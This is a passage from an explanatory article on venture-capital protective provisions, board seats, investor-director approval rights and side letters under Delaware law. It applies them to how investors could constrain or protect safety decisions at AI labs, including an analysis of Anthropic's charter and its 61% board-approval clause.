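| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | Any two series | D alone |
| At least 60% | Any two series | D alone |
| At least two-thirds | A and B | D and any one other |
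| At least 80% | All three | D and any two others |

Under a majority rule, Series D can grant or refuse consent by itself, although it has only 37.5% of the votes in the company. The earlier series still own all their shares, and the list of vetoes may be unchanged, but they can no longer exercise those vetoes without Series D. A 61% threshold would have required Series D to win support from other preferred holders. The earlier investors could have insisted on that threshold when the company needed preferred consent to create Series D, but any two of the three existing series could give that consent for all of them.

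If a down round lowers an investor's conversion price, that investor gains votes on these vetoes as well, so share counts alone may not determine who meets a voting threshold.

Delaware's corporate statute adds some protection by normally giving a class a separate vote on a charter amendment that changes the number of its authorized shares or adversely alters its powers. If the amendment harms only one series within the class, that series votes alone. These rules apply to amendments, so a company may be able to avoid the separate vote by rewriting its charter through a merger.

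### How a merger can get round a veto

A company can merge with a shell it has set up and carry on its business as before, but the merger agreement can replace the charter and exchange every preferred share for something else. In *Warner v. Chris-Craft* (1989), Delaware's corporate court, the Court of Chancery, held that a veto over harmful charter amendments did not cover a merger of this general kind. The court reasoned that converting the preferred shares into different ones harmed their holders, but changing the charter did not.

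Avatex tried the same route in 1998. The company was in poor financial shape, and its preferred holders alleged that all its remaining value belonged to them. Avatex formed a subsidiary, Xetava, and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into Xetava. The preferred holders would receive about 73% of Xetava's common stock and lose their priority over the common holders. Avatex's charter required two-thirds of one preferred series to approve any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The trial court followed *Warner* and found that the series had no vote.

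Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*. Chief Justice Veasey (1998) based his argument on the word "consolidation" in the veto clause. When companies consolidate, all of them disappear along with their charters, so a veto that covers consolidation must apply when the old charter ceases to exist, as Avatex's would in its merger with Xetava. The court disapproved of the term "strict construction" for reading these clauses but kept the rule that special rights need clear words and that courts will not presume them. Veasey also advised future drafters that a veto over amendments alone does not cover mergers, that adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" extends it to mergers that harm preferred stockholders by changing or eliminating the charter, and that a veto over any merger is broader still.

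Four years later, the venture firm Benchmark Capital lost a case because the charter of Juniper, a credit card company, did not follow this advice. Benchmark had invested $25 million in Juniper. In 2001 the Canadian bank CIBC invested $145 million in a senior Series C and took a majority of the votes and six of the eleven board seats. The charter still let the junior series vote on new senior stock and on material adverse changes to their rights. By early 2002 Juniper needed more money to satisfy banking regulators, and only CIBC would provide it, by paying $50 million for a new Series D.

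The junior investors could have vetoed a charter amendment to authorize Series D, so Juniper arranged to merge with a shell subsidiary instead. The merger would cut their priority in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million. Together with the sale of Series D, it would reduce their stake from about 29% to 7%.

The day before the merger was due, the judge in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* refused Benchmark's request for an injunction (Noble, 2002). He found that the veto over adverse changes probably did not apply because it did not mention mergers. He found that the veto over authorizing senior stock probably did not apply either, partly because another item in the same list did mention mergers, which suggested that the drafters had left them out of this one on purpose. But issuing the Series D shares after the merger was a separate act, and the junior holders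 had a vote on it.

That vote did not help Benchmark, because CIBC held a power known as the "Series C Trump", which let it waive the junior holders' votes unless doing so would diminish their "financial or economic rights". Noble thought those words could be read narrowly or broadly, and he resolved the doubt against Benchmark because it needed a clear right. He also noted that the junior investors would get little or nothing if Juniper failed for lack of money.

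The case shows that a court may enforce the literal terms of a veto even against investors who appear to have bargained for a wider one. It does not establish that a controlling investor may always treat earlier investors as this one did, because the ruling was preliminary and Benchmark's request for an injunction did not rely on its claims that the directors had breached their duties.

The NVCA has responded by naming more procedures in its model list, which now covers acts done "directly or indirectly" by merger, consolidation, conversion, transfer to another jurisdiction and several other procedures. Disputes continue over procedures that a charter does not name or describes imprecisely. Potter Anderson's *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group, Inc* describes a 2008 case in which preferred holders had a contractual right to approve a merger. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was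 different from a right to vote on it. The parent company could therefore use a short-form merger, a quicker procedure for an owner of 90% of each class entitled to vote, without owning 90% of the preferred.

In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a special vote threshold in the charter of Trade Desk, a listed company, did not apply to its planned conversion, a procedure that lets a corporation change its legal form or home state. If a lab relies on a supermajority vote to protect its purpose clause, that requirement could also fail to cover a conversion.

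### Waiver, forced conversion and pay-to-play

Preferred holders share most of their vetoes, and under the model charter the vote needed to amend a right is also enough to waive it for every holder. Under a majority rule, Series D could therefore waive the shared veto over senior stock, and the waiver would bind Series A, B and C. A veto that belongs to Series C alone is safer because only Series C holders can waive it, unless the charter gives a later investor an override like CIBC's.

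A forced conversion may eliminate even a separate series veto. In the Mary's Gone Crackers case, Series B's veto covered twelve kinds of act and mentioned mergers twice, but holders of 51% of all the preferred could convert every preferred share by consent. Series A made up about 55% of the authorized preferred and had few special rights to lose. In February 2012 the company asked for consent only from holders who had indicated they would agree. It obtained the required 51%, and the board deleted the preferred stock from the charter the same day.

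In *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc* (Parsons 2012), the judge upheld both steps. The terms of the Series B shares had always allowed conversion, so converting them did not "alter or change" their rights. By the time the board amended the charter, no Series B shares existed to vote on it. The judge accepted that the investor's reading of its veto made sense but found the charter's language too clear to allow it.

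A pay-to-play clause converts the shares of investors who stop contributing. In the model version, the company gives each preferred holder at least ten days' notice of a new round and offers it an allotment in proportion to its preferred stock. A holder that buys less than its full allotment loses some of its preferred shares, or all of them in a harsher version. The milder version uses this formula:

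shares converted = shares held × (allotment − shares bought) / allotment

Suppose the lab offers 20 million new preferred shares after Series D. The Series A investor holds 15% of the preferred, so its allotment is 3 million shares, but it can afford only 1 million. Two-thirds of its 15 million Series A shares therefore become common stock. If they convert one for one, it keeps those 10 million votes in a general stockholder vote but has only 6 million votes when the preferred vote separately. If the other investors buy their full allotments, the Series D investor will hold 72 million of the 108 million preferred shares. That is exactly enough to meet a two-thirds threshold by itself, which it could not do before the round.

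The Requisite Holders may also exempt a round from the clause. Under a majority rule, the Series D investor could exempt rounds it did not want to join and let the penalty apply to the others. A foundation that backed the lab early for public-spirited reasons would be especially exposed to the penalty, because its allotment might cost far more than its original investment.

### What a veto holder could stop an AI lab from doing

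The model list leaves most safety decisions to the board, but a lab that wants to change its ownership, governance or funding for safety reasons will often need the consent of the class of shares that holds the veto.

| What the lab wants to do | Relevant item on the list | Preferred consent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause training or delay a release | None | No |
| Withdraw a product or refuse a customer | None | No |
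| Publish, tighten or delete a safety policy | None | No, unless it is in the charter or bylaws |
| Give money to an outside safety institute | None, since a gift is not a payment on shares | No |
| Add a board seat for a safety trustee | Board size | Yes |
| Give a trust a special share that elects directors | New shares; charter | Usually |
| Sell preferred stock to a foundation on equal terms | New shares | Yes |
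| Shut down for safety reasons | Closure | Yes |

A veto holder could not stop a lab from pausing training, but it could block the lab from selling shares or borrowing if the pause left it short of money. In the example, the Series D investor could refuse its consent until training resumed. The less cash the lab had left, the closer this would come to a veto over the pause itself. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Even if a board clearly has the legal power to pause, its ability to keep the pause going may depend on who has to approve the next financing.

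A lab may also forgo revenue, such as by turning down military work or limiting sales of a risky product, without asking its preferred holders, because none of the listed vetoes covers ordinary business. Pressure can still come from other contracts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. It does not need a charter veto to do so.

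A board cannot take some cautious steps without the consent of the share class that holds the veto. It would need that consent to merge with a more cautious rival, and might need it to hand the lab's main models to a nonprofit for safekeeping, depending on whether the models amount to substantially all the lab's assets. NVCA's drafters suggest that the clause could name important assets, such as intellectual property, which would make it clearer whether the veto covers such a transfer.

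Whether a lab needs the preferred stockholders' consent to add a safety trustee depends on the trustee's role. The board can hire an adviser or form a safety committee from its existing members without that consent. If one of the seats elected by all stockholders together is vacant, the stockholders or the remaining directors may be able to fill it without a separate preferred vote. Adding a seat requires consent because it changes the size of the board.

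Creating a special share that elects directors also requires a charter amendment. If the preferred holders have the broad veto over amendments, they have to approve it. Under the milder version, the company could argue that a share with no claim to money does not harm the preferred stock's special rights, and it might be helped by the courts' insistence on clear wording. That argument would be much weaker if the new share took away a seat that the preferred holders elect. Whichever veto applies, the stockholders as a whole also have to approve a new class of this kind. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic, before it listed, asked its shareholders to approve a special class giving its co-founders voting control.

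Veto holders have the most power over a new investor who shares the lab's mission. They can block a sale of preferred stock to that investor even if the investor offers a higher price and asks for nothing except a promise of caution. The lab could avoid the veto by accepting a gift, borrowing less than the debt limit, or selling common stock if the charter exempts junior shares. But according to NVCA's drafters, many venture investors will not let a company authorize much additional common stock, so there may be few shares to sell. A note that converts into preferred stock later may also fail, because the veto may include an optional phrase that extends it to any promise to issue shares.

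### How a veto could protect a safety commitment

As in Larkspur's case, preferred stockholders who can veto any charter amendment could keep a later board from deleting a promise to have outsiders test each model before release. The narrower veto, which covers only changes to the preferred stock's special rights, would probably not help, because a promise to the public is not one of those rights.

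Ordinary investors negotiated the veto to protect their money, so they may waive it once such a promise starts to cost them. The lab could instead issue a small Series S to a foundation and give that series its own veto over changes to the promise. As a stockholder, the foundation would not have a director's duty to consider the company's other interests, so it could refuse a change on safety grounds alone.

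The court cases suggest how to draft Series S. It would need a separate series vote, so that a large later round could not outvote it. The veto would have to explicitly cover mergers, conversions and moves to another state. No other holder should be able to waive it, and the forced conversion and pay-to-play clauses should not apply to Series S. The usual conversion at a public offering would also end the veto unless the charter exempted Series S. Anthropic avoided that problem by making its trust's Class T share common stock. Its charter also has separate vote thresholds for changing the trust's powers.

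The foundation's veto would also need to cover the release of untested models. If the foundation could only block changes to the promise, the board might leave the text alone and release an untested model anyway. The charter could forbid such a release without Series S's consent, which would give the foundation its own right to enforce in court. A judge might still hesitate to halt a valuable product. In *Fletcher*, the court let the company's notes stand because money could make up for the investor's loss. A foundation could answer that money cannot make up for a dangerous release, but none of these cases involved a veto held for a public purpose, so it is hard to predict how a court would respond.

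While the founders own all the shares, they can create Series S without anyone else's consent. After the first venture round, they would usually need the preferred holders' consent, and after Series D in the example, a single investor could block the new series.

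## Board seats and the approval of investor directors

The usual protective provisions leave training, testing and release to the board, so an investor who wants a say in those decisions needs a director on it. One director on a board of five or seven can be outvoted every time, but can decide the outcome when the others split evenly. Some contracts also require the investor director's approval for listed decisions. Anthropic's charter once allowed such a requirement, which could have kept the directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust from acting alone.

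### How a class of shares elects a director

A charter can reserve a board seat for one class of shares. In the sample wording of NVCA's model voting agreement, the preferred holders elect one director "exclusively and as a separate class". Common holders have no vote on that seat even if they own most of the company. Under Delaware law, only the class that elected the director can vote to remove them without cause. Founders with 80% of all the votes therefore could not remove an investor director merely for opposing them.

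The preferred holders vote together to fill this seat, as they do to use their vetoes, so the largest holder may choose the director. A Series D investor with 60% of the preferred votes could fill the seat by itself from the day it invested. An early investor can protect its seat through the voting agreement.

An investor that does not get a seat may ask for a board observer. Under NVCA's standard terms, the observer attends meetings and receives the same papers as the directors, at the same time, but cannot vote. The company can ask the observer to leave, or withhold papers, to protect legal privilege or trade secrets or to avoid a conflict of interest. Observers do not owe a director's duties. In *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that two observers did not have a director's liability for misstatements in a company's offering documents, partly because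 they could not vote and stockholders could not remove them.

Observers can still influence decisions because they learn of them early and can argue about them. NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) lists observer rights with board seats among the rights that matter when the US government reviews a foreign investment for national security. Microsoft had a non-voting observer at OpenAI from late 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up the role while competition authorities were examining its ties to the lab.

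Board access is especially sensitive when an investor also backs a rival. NVCA's definition of a competitor exempts a financial firm that owns less than 20% of a rival, unless the firm can name a director to the rival's board. A fund with a board seat at one AI lab could therefore count as a competitor of another. The drafters note that most large venture funds expect a specific exemption, and they advise caution with strategic investors that may be actual competitors.

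### Why one seat can decide a vote

The outsider on Larkspur's board has the deciding vote when the two founders and the two investor directors disagree. If the outsider resigns, either pair can block any board resolution.

Who benefits from a deadlock depends on what happens if the board passes no resolution. Suppose the founders want to release a model and the investor directors want another month of testing. A two-two split lets the release go ahead if the board has already delegated releases to management, but blocks it if each release needs the board's approval.

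After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive in 2023, founders of other AI companies reexamined their own boards. Pasricha's *The OpenAI Drama Spurs Soul-Searching at AI Startups* describes Puzzle, an accounting start-up whose board consisted of its co-founder Sasha Orloff and one investor. Orloff hurried to add a third director. On a board of two, each director can block the other, so whoever chooses the third may determine who wins every later disagreement.

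### A director's vote and a director's approval

If Larkspur's board votes four to one to hire a new chief executive, and the investor director is the one against, the hire normally goes ahead. Under an approval right, the company promises in the investors' rights agreement not to take certain steps unless the board approves them and the investor director votes in favour. If hiring a chief executive is one of those steps, going ahead on a four-to-one vote without her support would breach the contract. The investor director still can't pass anything alone, but the others need her vote for the steps the agreement covers.

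NVCA's model term sheet lists decisions that the parties may choose to make subject to the investor director's approval. They include hiring and dismissing executive officers, changing their pay, borrowing above a set limit outside the budget, and doing business with insiders. The list also includes entering a new line of business or leaving the current one, and selling or licensing important technology outside the ordinary course. These items reach further into management than the vetoes that preferred holders exercise as a class. A lab that accepted the whole list could tighten its safety tests without the investor director's approval, but it would need that approval to dismiss a chief executive who ignored the tests, and probably to hand its models to a nonprofit or stop selling AI systems altogether.

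The consequences of acting without the investor director's approval depend on which document requires it. If the investors' rights agreement requires it, the investors have a claim for breach of contract. If the charter also requires it, the board lacks authority to act without it, and a court may treat the decision as invalid.

### The difference in duty

Even a majority stockholder is free to vote as it likes. In *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a majority stockholder did not have to sell its shares just because a sale would benefit the minority. Controlling stockholders have some duties when they use their power over a company, but a director's duty to act in good faith for all the stockholders is much broader.

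Partners in venture funds often serve as directors of companies in which their funds hold shares. A partner might conclude, as a director, that adding a safety clause to the charter would be good for the company and vote to propose it. Her fund could then vote its preferred shares against the amendment because it expected the clause to reduce its profit.

Requiring an investor director's approval is less useful to a self-interested investor than a class veto over the same decision. A fund can refuse its consent as a stockholder to get a better price, but its partner on the board would breach her duty as a director if she withheld approval for that reason. Founders therefore have a reason to offer director approval when investors ask for a veto. However, a director's motive is hard to prove, and a careful director can usually point to some business ground for her vote. Directors elected by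 a safety trust owe the same duty, so they cannot simply follow the trustees' instructions.

### The conflict in *Trados*

Preferred and common holders may want opposite things from the board because preferred holders are paid first. Suppose investors own 40% of a company and can take either the first $58 million from a sale or their 40% share of the price. The company has an offer of $60 million. If it turns the offer down, it has an even chance of being worth $120 million or $10 million.

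| | Investors receive | Common holders receive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell now | $58m | $2m | $60m |
| Continue, and it goes well | $58m | $62m | $120m |
| Continue, and it goes badly | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Continue, on average | $34m | $31m | $65m |

Continuing is worth more in total, but it would cost the investors $24 million on average, so they want to sell. The common holders want to continue because they have little to lose.

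*In re Trados* (2013), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, arose from a sale at a similar price. Trados made translation software, and its venture investors held preferred stock with a prior claim to $57.9 million. In 2005 its board sold the company for $60 million. Of that, $7.8 million went to managers under a bonus plan the board had adopted to encourage them to support a sale. The preferred holders received the other $52.2 million and the common holders received nothing. Without the bonuses, the common holders would have received $2.1 million. One of them, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued the directors.

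The judge, J. Travis Laster, found that six of the seven directors had conflicts. Three worked for funds that held preferred stock, two were executives who shared in the bonuses, and one had close business ties to one of the funds. The directors therefore had to prove that the deal was entirely fair, Delaware's most demanding test. Laster reasoned that preferred holders' special rights come from their contract, and that once the company has honoured it, directors should generally prefer the interests of the common stockholders, who own whatever is left.

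The directors won even though they had not considered the common holders' interests separately or taken steps to protect them, a process Laster criticised. He found that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, because Trados was unlikely to grow faster than the 8% dividend building up on the preferred. The common holders had therefore received a fair price of zero. The case suggests that it is risky for an investor director to support a sale her fund wants without some protection for the common holders, such as a committee of independent directors or a separate vote.

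This conflict is strongest when a company is worth about as much as its investors' prior claims. The conflict was remote for most of Anthropic's investors in May 2026, when the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, because earlier investors had far more to gain from growth than from getting their money back. The newest investors were closer to the Trados funds' position. Under standard terms, their prior claim equaled the price they had just paid, so any fall in the company's value would make that claim matter to them.

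### How a public benefit purpose changes the duty

Both sides in *Trados* argued about money for stockholders. Harm to people outside the company would not appear in the table above. The directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh that harm, along with the company's stated purpose. In Anthropic's case, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

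Directors who sell an ordinary company for cash generally have to seek the best price. If the company in the table were a public benefit corporation, its board could turn down the $60 million offer and accept $55 million from a buyer that promised to keep testing its models. That would cost the investors $3 million and the common holders $2 million. Delaware's statute protects such a decision if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

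An investor director whose fund would gain from a sale still has a conflict, so the problem in *Trados* remains. The law does not fix how much weight a board must give to safety. A board could weigh the risks and still choose the higher price, and members of the public could not sue over that decision. A public benefit purpose lets a director lawfully choose caution at the stockholders' expense, but it rarely requires her to. Similar doubts apply to OpenAI, which became a public benefit corporation in 2025 under a nonprofit that appoints its directors. A researcher who wrote a paper on such arrangements told Fortune (2026) that the people guarding OpenAI's mission are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023".

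### The 61% clause in Anthropic's charter

Sometime between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a clause on board approvals to its charter. The clause applied while the preferred holders were entitled to elect a director, called the Electing Preferred Director. Under the clause, board approval of matters set out in the investors' rights agreement "may" require the vote of either that director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. The agreement was private, so a reader of the charter could see the voting rule but not which decisions it covered.

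The board was then designed to have five seats. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier version of the charter, under which the trust could elect two directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The preferred holders and the voting common holders would each elect one. Assume that all five seats were filled, including the trust's three.

| Directors voting in favour | Share of the board | Ordinary decision | Listed decision |
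| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three trust-elected | 60% | Passes | Fails |
| Three trust-elected and the common holders' director | 80% | Passes | Passes |
| Three trust-elected and the investor director | 80% | Passes | Passes |
| Two trust-elected and the common holders' director | 60% | Passes | Fails |
| Two trust-elected and the investor director | 60% | Passes | Passes |

The three trust-elected directors would have had a majority, but on listed matters they would have needed one more vote, from either of the other two directors. The investor director therefore did not have an outright veto, since the other four could overrule her. However, she was the only director who could block a three-to-two decision when in the minority.

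The effect of the threshold depends on how many directors are serving.

| Directors serving | Votes for a simple majority | Votes for at least 61% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 4 (80%) |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 (57%) | 5 (71%) |

On a board of four or six, any simple majority of the serving directors also meets the 61% test. On a board of five or seven, the test requires one vote more than a simple majority. Three directors out of five are 60% of the board, and 61 is the next whole percentage, which suggests that the drafters had a five-seat board in mind. With seven directors, four of them trust-elected, the trust's directors would again need one other director's vote.

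Under Delaware's default rule, a board decides by a majority of the directors present, provided there is a quorum. The 61% test, by contrast, counted every serving director, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against. If one of five directors missed a meeting and the investor director opposed a listed decision, the decision could not pass, because the three remaining votes were only 60% of the board.

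The clause limited what the trust's three directors could do on their own, but together they could still block anything the other two proposed. As in a deadlock, the effect on safety depends on whether the directors need to block a decision or make one. The three could refuse to approve a dangerous release if it needed a board vote. But if management had the authority to release the model and refused to stop, the board might have to replace the chief executive, and the 61% test would apply if dismissal was on the list.

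Drake Thomas, who bought the March 2025 charter from Delaware and published it, thought the clause probably meant that three trust-elected directors could not take some actions alone, "plausibly" including dismissing the chief executive. The clause moderately lowered his estimate of the trust's formal power, but he was more worried about the trustees' expertise in AI safety and how engaged they were. Thomas is not a corporate lawyer and had not seen the investors' rights agreement, and he said he might be missing something important.

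His suspicion about the chief executive is reasonable, since dismissing executive officers is on NVCA's model list, but that does not show it was on Anthropic's. Anthropic's list might equally have covered only loans, insider dealings and large purchases, in which case the clause would have had little effect on the trust's oversight. Because the charter referred to a private contract, the company and the required majority of investors could also have lengthened or shortened the list at a later funding round without amending the charter.

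### The chief executive's extra vote

The same part of the charter gave the chief executive an additional vote to break ties on the board, provided he was serving as a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. A board of five or seven directors cannot tie if all of them vote yes or no, but it can if a seat is vacant or a director abstains.

Anthropic's board had a vacancy in the months before its listing. The LessWrong contributor loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed the holders of its seven seats that October:

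- The common holders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei.
- The preferred holders had elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, by a process of elimination, Chris Liddell. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie. While the seat was empty, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but its directors did not hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment earlier in the year also named six directors, so the company had been in a similar position then.

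Amodei would not have had the extra vote on a motion to dismiss him, because he had a conflict of interest. If he attended and the board split three to three, the motion would still have failed for lack of a majority. If he stayed away, the default rule would have let three of the five directors present dismiss him. Under a 61% test, three votes would not have been enough whether or not he attended, because they were only half of the six serving directors.

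The extra vote would not have let the chief executive override the investor director on a listed matter. The charter based proportions on the number of votes. With six directors, a 3–3 tie plus the extra vote gives four votes out of seven, or 57%. With four directors, a 2–2 tie plus the extra vote gives three out of five, or 60%. Both are below the required 61%.

### What happened to the clause

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 as it prepared to list its shares, and loops found that the amended charter no longer contained the 61% clause. In February, the trust had gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The 61% rule may therefore have applied to a seven-seat board for several months, or Anthropic may have dropped it when the board grew.

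The investor director kept one smaller power in the September charter. If the company issued certain kinds of stock without her approval, such as shares under a new employee option plan, the preferred holders' anti-dilution protection could take effect. Suppose a company with 100 million shares and a $50 conversion price grants options on 5 million shares at $20 each. Under the formula in NVCA's term sheet, the conversion price falls to $50 × 102/105, or about $48.57, and each preferred share converts into about 3% more common stock. The board can still issue the options over her objection, but the adjustment dilutes the common holders and employees.

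The loss of the charter clause did not necessarily end the investor director's other approval rights. A company can promise by contract to obtain a particular director's consent, and since 2024 Delaware's statute has expressly allowed it to make such promises to its stockholders. loops thought the investors' rights agreement, which was still private at the time, probably still gave her some powers.

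On October 26, 2026, Anthropic publicly filed an investors' rights agreement, one of the 33 exhibits that Rijo lists. Anyone can check whether its covenants list decisions that need the investor director's approval. Such a list would show whether dismissing the chief executive required that approval in 2026, but not necessarily in March 2025, since companies usually replace this agreement at each funding round. If the filed version has no list, the parties may have deleted it along with the charter clause. Thomas's guess about the chief executive would then remain unconfirmed until someone published the earlier agreement.

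The listing in November changed who fills the investor director's seat. Zinner reports that the general stockholder vote now elects three directors and the trust elects four. The founders' company holds a majority of the general vote, so it can fill all three of those seats by itself. The preferred holders no longer have their own seat, so nobody could exercise an approval right that depended on their director unless the contract named a replacement. When all seven directors are serving, the trust's four can outvote the other three on any decision that needs only a simple majority.

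## Side letters and stockholder agreements

Some investors get their strongest rights from a side letter, which is a contract between the company and one investor, usually signed at the same closing as the round's main documents. Most other shareholders never see it, and even the other investors in the round may not. Anthropic's 61% clause also depended on an unpublished list, but that list was in the investors' rights agreement, so the investors who signed the agreement could read it.

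The charter binds every shareholder, including those who buy shares years later, whereas a contract binds only those who sign it. Larger investors can vote to change a small investor's rights under the shared agreements, but nobody can change a side letter without its holder's consent. An investor with few preferred shares may therefore be better protected by a side letter than by the preferred stock's class veto.

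### What side letters contain

| Term | What it does | Possible use at an AI lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information rights | The company sends the investor reports that smaller holders don't get | Results of safety tests before a release |
| Participation in later rounds | The investor may buy a set part of each new issue | A foundation keeps its percentage as the lab grows |
| Most-favoured terms | If another investor gets better terms, this one can claim them too | An early backer matches a later one's rights |
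| Consent rights | The company needs the investor's agreement before listed steps | A veto over releasing untested models |
| Limit on shareholding | The investor may not own more than a stated percentage | A cloud supplier's stake stays small |
| Promise not to seek control (a "standstill") | The investor won't bid for the company or campaign for board seats | A rival developer invests without becoming a bidder |

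Many side letters are routine. Venture funds often ask for a management rights letter, which lets them consult the company's managers and inspect its books. Its main purpose is to help funds that hold pension money meet a condition of American pension law.

A most-favoured-nation clause can let an investor claim special rights that a company gives to other investors. Suppose a lab called Larkspur gives a foundation a veto over releasing untested models, and its Series B investor has such a clause with no exceptions. That investor can claim the same veto, and if it also backs a rival lab, it might use the veto to delay Larkspur's products. A lab that wants to give one holder a safety right has to check its older side letters for these clauses first.

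Signing a later contract can also cancel a side letter by accident, because standard investment agreements usually contain a clause cancelling all earlier deals on the same subject. In *ESG Capital Partners II v. Passport* (2015), an investor in a fund said it had a side deal for more Facebook shares than its standard terms gave it. Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to enforce the deal, partly because the investor had later signed a subscription agreement with such a clause. A foundation that signs a new investors' rights agreement at each funding round could lose its safety letter the same way unless the new agreement preserves it.

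### Control without votes

Under the default rules of corporate law, shareholders have control in proportion to their votes. Rauterberg (2021) argues in *The Separation of Voting and Control* that shareholders use contracts to break this link. Until Uber listed in May 2019, an agreement among its shareholders determined all twelve of its directors. Investors such as Benchmark, TPG and SoftBank could each name particular directors, and the parties, who together held a majority of the votes, promised to vote for one another's choices.

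Contracts can restrict shareholders' rights more than charters can because they rest on personal consent. A majority can amend a charter over a shareholder's objection, so the law limits what a charter may take away. For example, a charter can't abolish shareholders' power to remove directors, but a shareholder may promise not to use it. Unlike a charter amendment, a change to a contract isn't subject to an automatic board veto and doesn't require a vote of the other shareholders.

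Rauterberg found that about 15% of the companies that listed over a six-year period were subject to a stockholder agreement when they listed, though lawyers had assumed that such agreements hardly mattered in public companies. The vast majority of these agreements gave particular shareholders the right to nominate directors, and more than half included promises about how to vote. In most of the agreements, the company promised to support the nominees. A substantial minority gave particular shareholders vetoes over major decisions such as merging, dismissing the chief executive or changing the line of business.

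The 15% figure covers only agreements that continued after a listing. It excludes those that ended at the listing, as Uber's did, and doesn't measure how common the agreements are among companies that stay private. For unlisted labs, the study is therefore better evidence of what contracts can do than of how common such terms are.

Anthropic's filing shows another way to transfer votes by contract. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits that give Dario Amodei the votes on shares owned by two charities. The charities keep the shares but cannot simply take the votes back.

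### What other shareholders cannot see

The law professor Jill Fisch accepts that companies may tailor their governance but objects when they do so in private contracts. *Private Ordering and the Role of Shareholder Agreements*, a working paper she later published as *Stealth Governance*, examined the shareholder agreements of venture-backed start-ups. These agreements settle matters that other companies put in the charter or bylaws, where any shareholder can find them. An employee deciding whether to exercise stock options, or a small investor buying from a departing founder, may not know that someone else can veto a sale of the company.

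She surveyed the subjects that the agreements and court cases cover. Her survey establishes that governance can be hidden, but it doesn't measure how much anyone loses by it. A case from the following year illustrates the stakes. In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), minority shareholders had signed an agreement waiving their right to have a court value their shares in a merger. When the company was sold and they received little, they asked for a valuation anyway. Delaware's Supreme Court held them to the agreement.

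Rauterberg's point about consent answers Fisch when a shareholder has knowingly given up a right of its own, as the court thought the shareholders in *Manti* had. It is a weaker answer when the company makes the promise. If Larkspur promises one investor that it won't replace its chief executive without that investor's permission, the promise restricts the board that every other shareholder relies on, even though those shareholders haven't agreed to it.

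Listing does not solve this completely, because some disclosure rules apply only to holders of voting securities. The sections on principal holders and related persons in Anthropic's prospectus are limited in this way, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the company's largest relationships are therefore missing from the sections where readers would look for them. The contracts are in the filing, but readers have to piece the relationships together from exhibits and footnotes.

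### The *Moelis* dispute

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company and took it public in 2014. Around that time, the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent before taking any of 18 kinds of action, including issuing stock, borrowing above a set amount and appointing senior officers. Lawyers call such promises pre-approval covenants. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

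In February 2024, J. Travis Laster, the judge in *Trados*, ruled for the fund. Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute, a company's board manages it unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and a private contract is neither. Laster first asked whether the agreement was an ordinary commercial bargain, such as a loan with conditions, or a way of governing the company, and decided it was the latter. He then asked whether it stopped directors from using their own judgment on important matters, and found that the covenants together restricted them so much that the board was hardly a board. Moelis kept the right to propose directors and have the company nominate them. Laster added that the company could have lawfully given its founder much the same vetoes by putting them in the charter.

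The ruling alarmed lawyers because many companies had signed similar agreements. Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the statute, effective August 2024. It lets a company promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. The charter need not mention the arrangement. The section also covers agreements made before that date, but not lawsuits already under way by then, so the *Moelis* appeal continued under the old law.

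On January 20, 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without deciding whether he had been right about the covenants. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, the court reasoned that Delaware law would have allowed the company to adopt the same terms by amending its charter, so any defect made the covenants "voidable" and not "void". A voidable act stands until a court sets it aside, and a court can refuse to do so if the challenger waited too long, a defence known as laches. Laches does not apply to a void act, which has no legal effect.

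The court held that the pension fund's claim arose in 2014, when the company signed the agreement, and used the three-year limit for comparable claims as its guide (HSF Kramer, 2026). The fund sued about nine years after the signing, which was too late. The court did not rule on whether the covenants were valid on their face, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court also avoided the substance of section 122(18).

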